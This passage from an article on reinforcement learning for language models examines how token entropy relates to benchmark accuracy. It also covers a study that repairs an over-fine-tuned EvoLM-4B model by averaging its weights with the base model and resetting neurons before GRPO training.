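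In programming, which the training did not cover, keeping entropy high halved the score on LiveCodeBench. Across the trained versions of the model, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy on this test was −0.89, so versions with lower entropy tended to score higher. This is possibly because the team sampled every model at a temperature of 1, and one badly chosen token can break a program. The correlation between entropy and pass@64 was only −0.19, which suggests that the high-entropy models could still write most of the programs, but less reliably. If so, sampling at a lower temperature might recover much of the loss.

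On IFEval, which tests whether models follow format rules, the relation went the other way, with a correlation of +0.63 between entropy and accuracy. On the five mathematics tests, the correlation ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the correlation on IFEval was −0.83, though this figure appears to come from only six versions of the model. A developer would need to know the task and the starting model to tell from a model's entropy whether its accuracy was likely to be high or low.

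The last two rows of the table show that the narrowing comes from reinforcing successful answers, which mostly makes already likely tokens more likely. Learning from failures spreads probability over other tokens. Training on successes or failures alone gave lower average accuracy in mathematics than training on both, so reinforcing successes also contributes to the model's improvement.

The choice of training problems had a similar effect. Training on 616 similar problems instead of the full set lowered final entropy from 0.12 to 0.02 nats and pass@64 from 74% to 70%, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests was 45%, compared with 44% for the full set. (Entropy with the full set was higher here than in the table because these runs updated the model less often per batch.) In these experiments, lower entropy usually reduced the share of problems solved within 64 attempts and had little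 effect on the accuracy of a single answer in mathematics.

### Repairing an overtrained model

Low entropy may do more harm when it is present before reinforcement learning begins. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs. Token entropy was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32, but accuracy on a standard mathematics test was similar, at 15.2% and 15.8%. The researchers then trained both versions with GRPO.

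They also tried to repair the overtrained version before reinforcement learning. They began by averaging each of its weights with the corresponding weight in the base model, so a weight that SFT had moved from 0.10 to 0.50 went back to 0.30. Then they looked for the tokens on which the overtrained model's entropy differed most from the base model's, estimated which neurons (small groups of weights) contributed most to the scores of those tokens, and reset them to their base values. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge:

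| Starting point | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% | 7.9 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 10.0% | 14.9% | 4.9 |
| 32 epochs, then repair | 5.4% | 17.5% | 12.1 |

The overtrained model started slightly ahead of the moderately trained one and finished behind it, consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding about long SFT. The repaired model gained 12.1 points, but only after the repair had lowered its accuracy by almost half. Final scores are a fairer comparison, and there the repaired model was 2.6 points above the unrepaired model and 0.5 above the moderate SFT model. Averaging the weights accounted for 2.1 of the 2.6 points, and resetting neurons accounted for the rest.

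A second experiment, with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks that require using tools, showed a smaller effect. After reinforcement learning, the average score was 53.8% with moderate SFT, 52.5% with excessive SFT and 53.9% with the repair. On the retail tasks, the repaired model scored 77.0%, below the 78.3% for moderate SFT, although Liu and colleagues write that the repair matched or beat moderate SFT on both sets of service tasks. On the airline tasks, the model with excessive SFT scored highest, at 19.9%, and the repair lowered this to 17.5%.

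The repair raised entropy, but we cannot conclude from this that higher entropy caused the improvement. Long SFT had also moved a small share of the weights very far from their original values, and averaging undid half of that shift. Averaging may also have restored general knowledge that SFT had damaged. When the team kept more of the base model, final scores rose on the three non-mathematical tests and tended to fall in mathematics. Applying the repair to the moderately trained model had the same effect, raising its final score outside mathematics from 14.1% to 16.3% and lowering its mathematics score from 20.0% to 18.9%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the base model's general knowledge.

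During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model's gradients, which are used to calculate weight changes, were much larger than the moderately trained model's, yet its weights moved less and its rewards improved less. This also suggests a problem beyond identical samples, because answers too alike to provide a learning signal should have produced small gradients.

To isolate the effect of entropy, researchers would have to raise it in the overtrained model without restoring any of the base model's weights. Label smoothing raised entropy, but the resulting model learned even worse in the single run that tested it. Researchers could also sample the overtrained model at a higher temperature during reinforcement learning, so that its entropy matches that of the moderately trained model. If it then learned as well as that model, low entropy would be the likely cause of the earlier failure.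 If it did not, the cause could still be a lack of useful alternatives, because a higher temperature adds nonsense as well as useful outputs.
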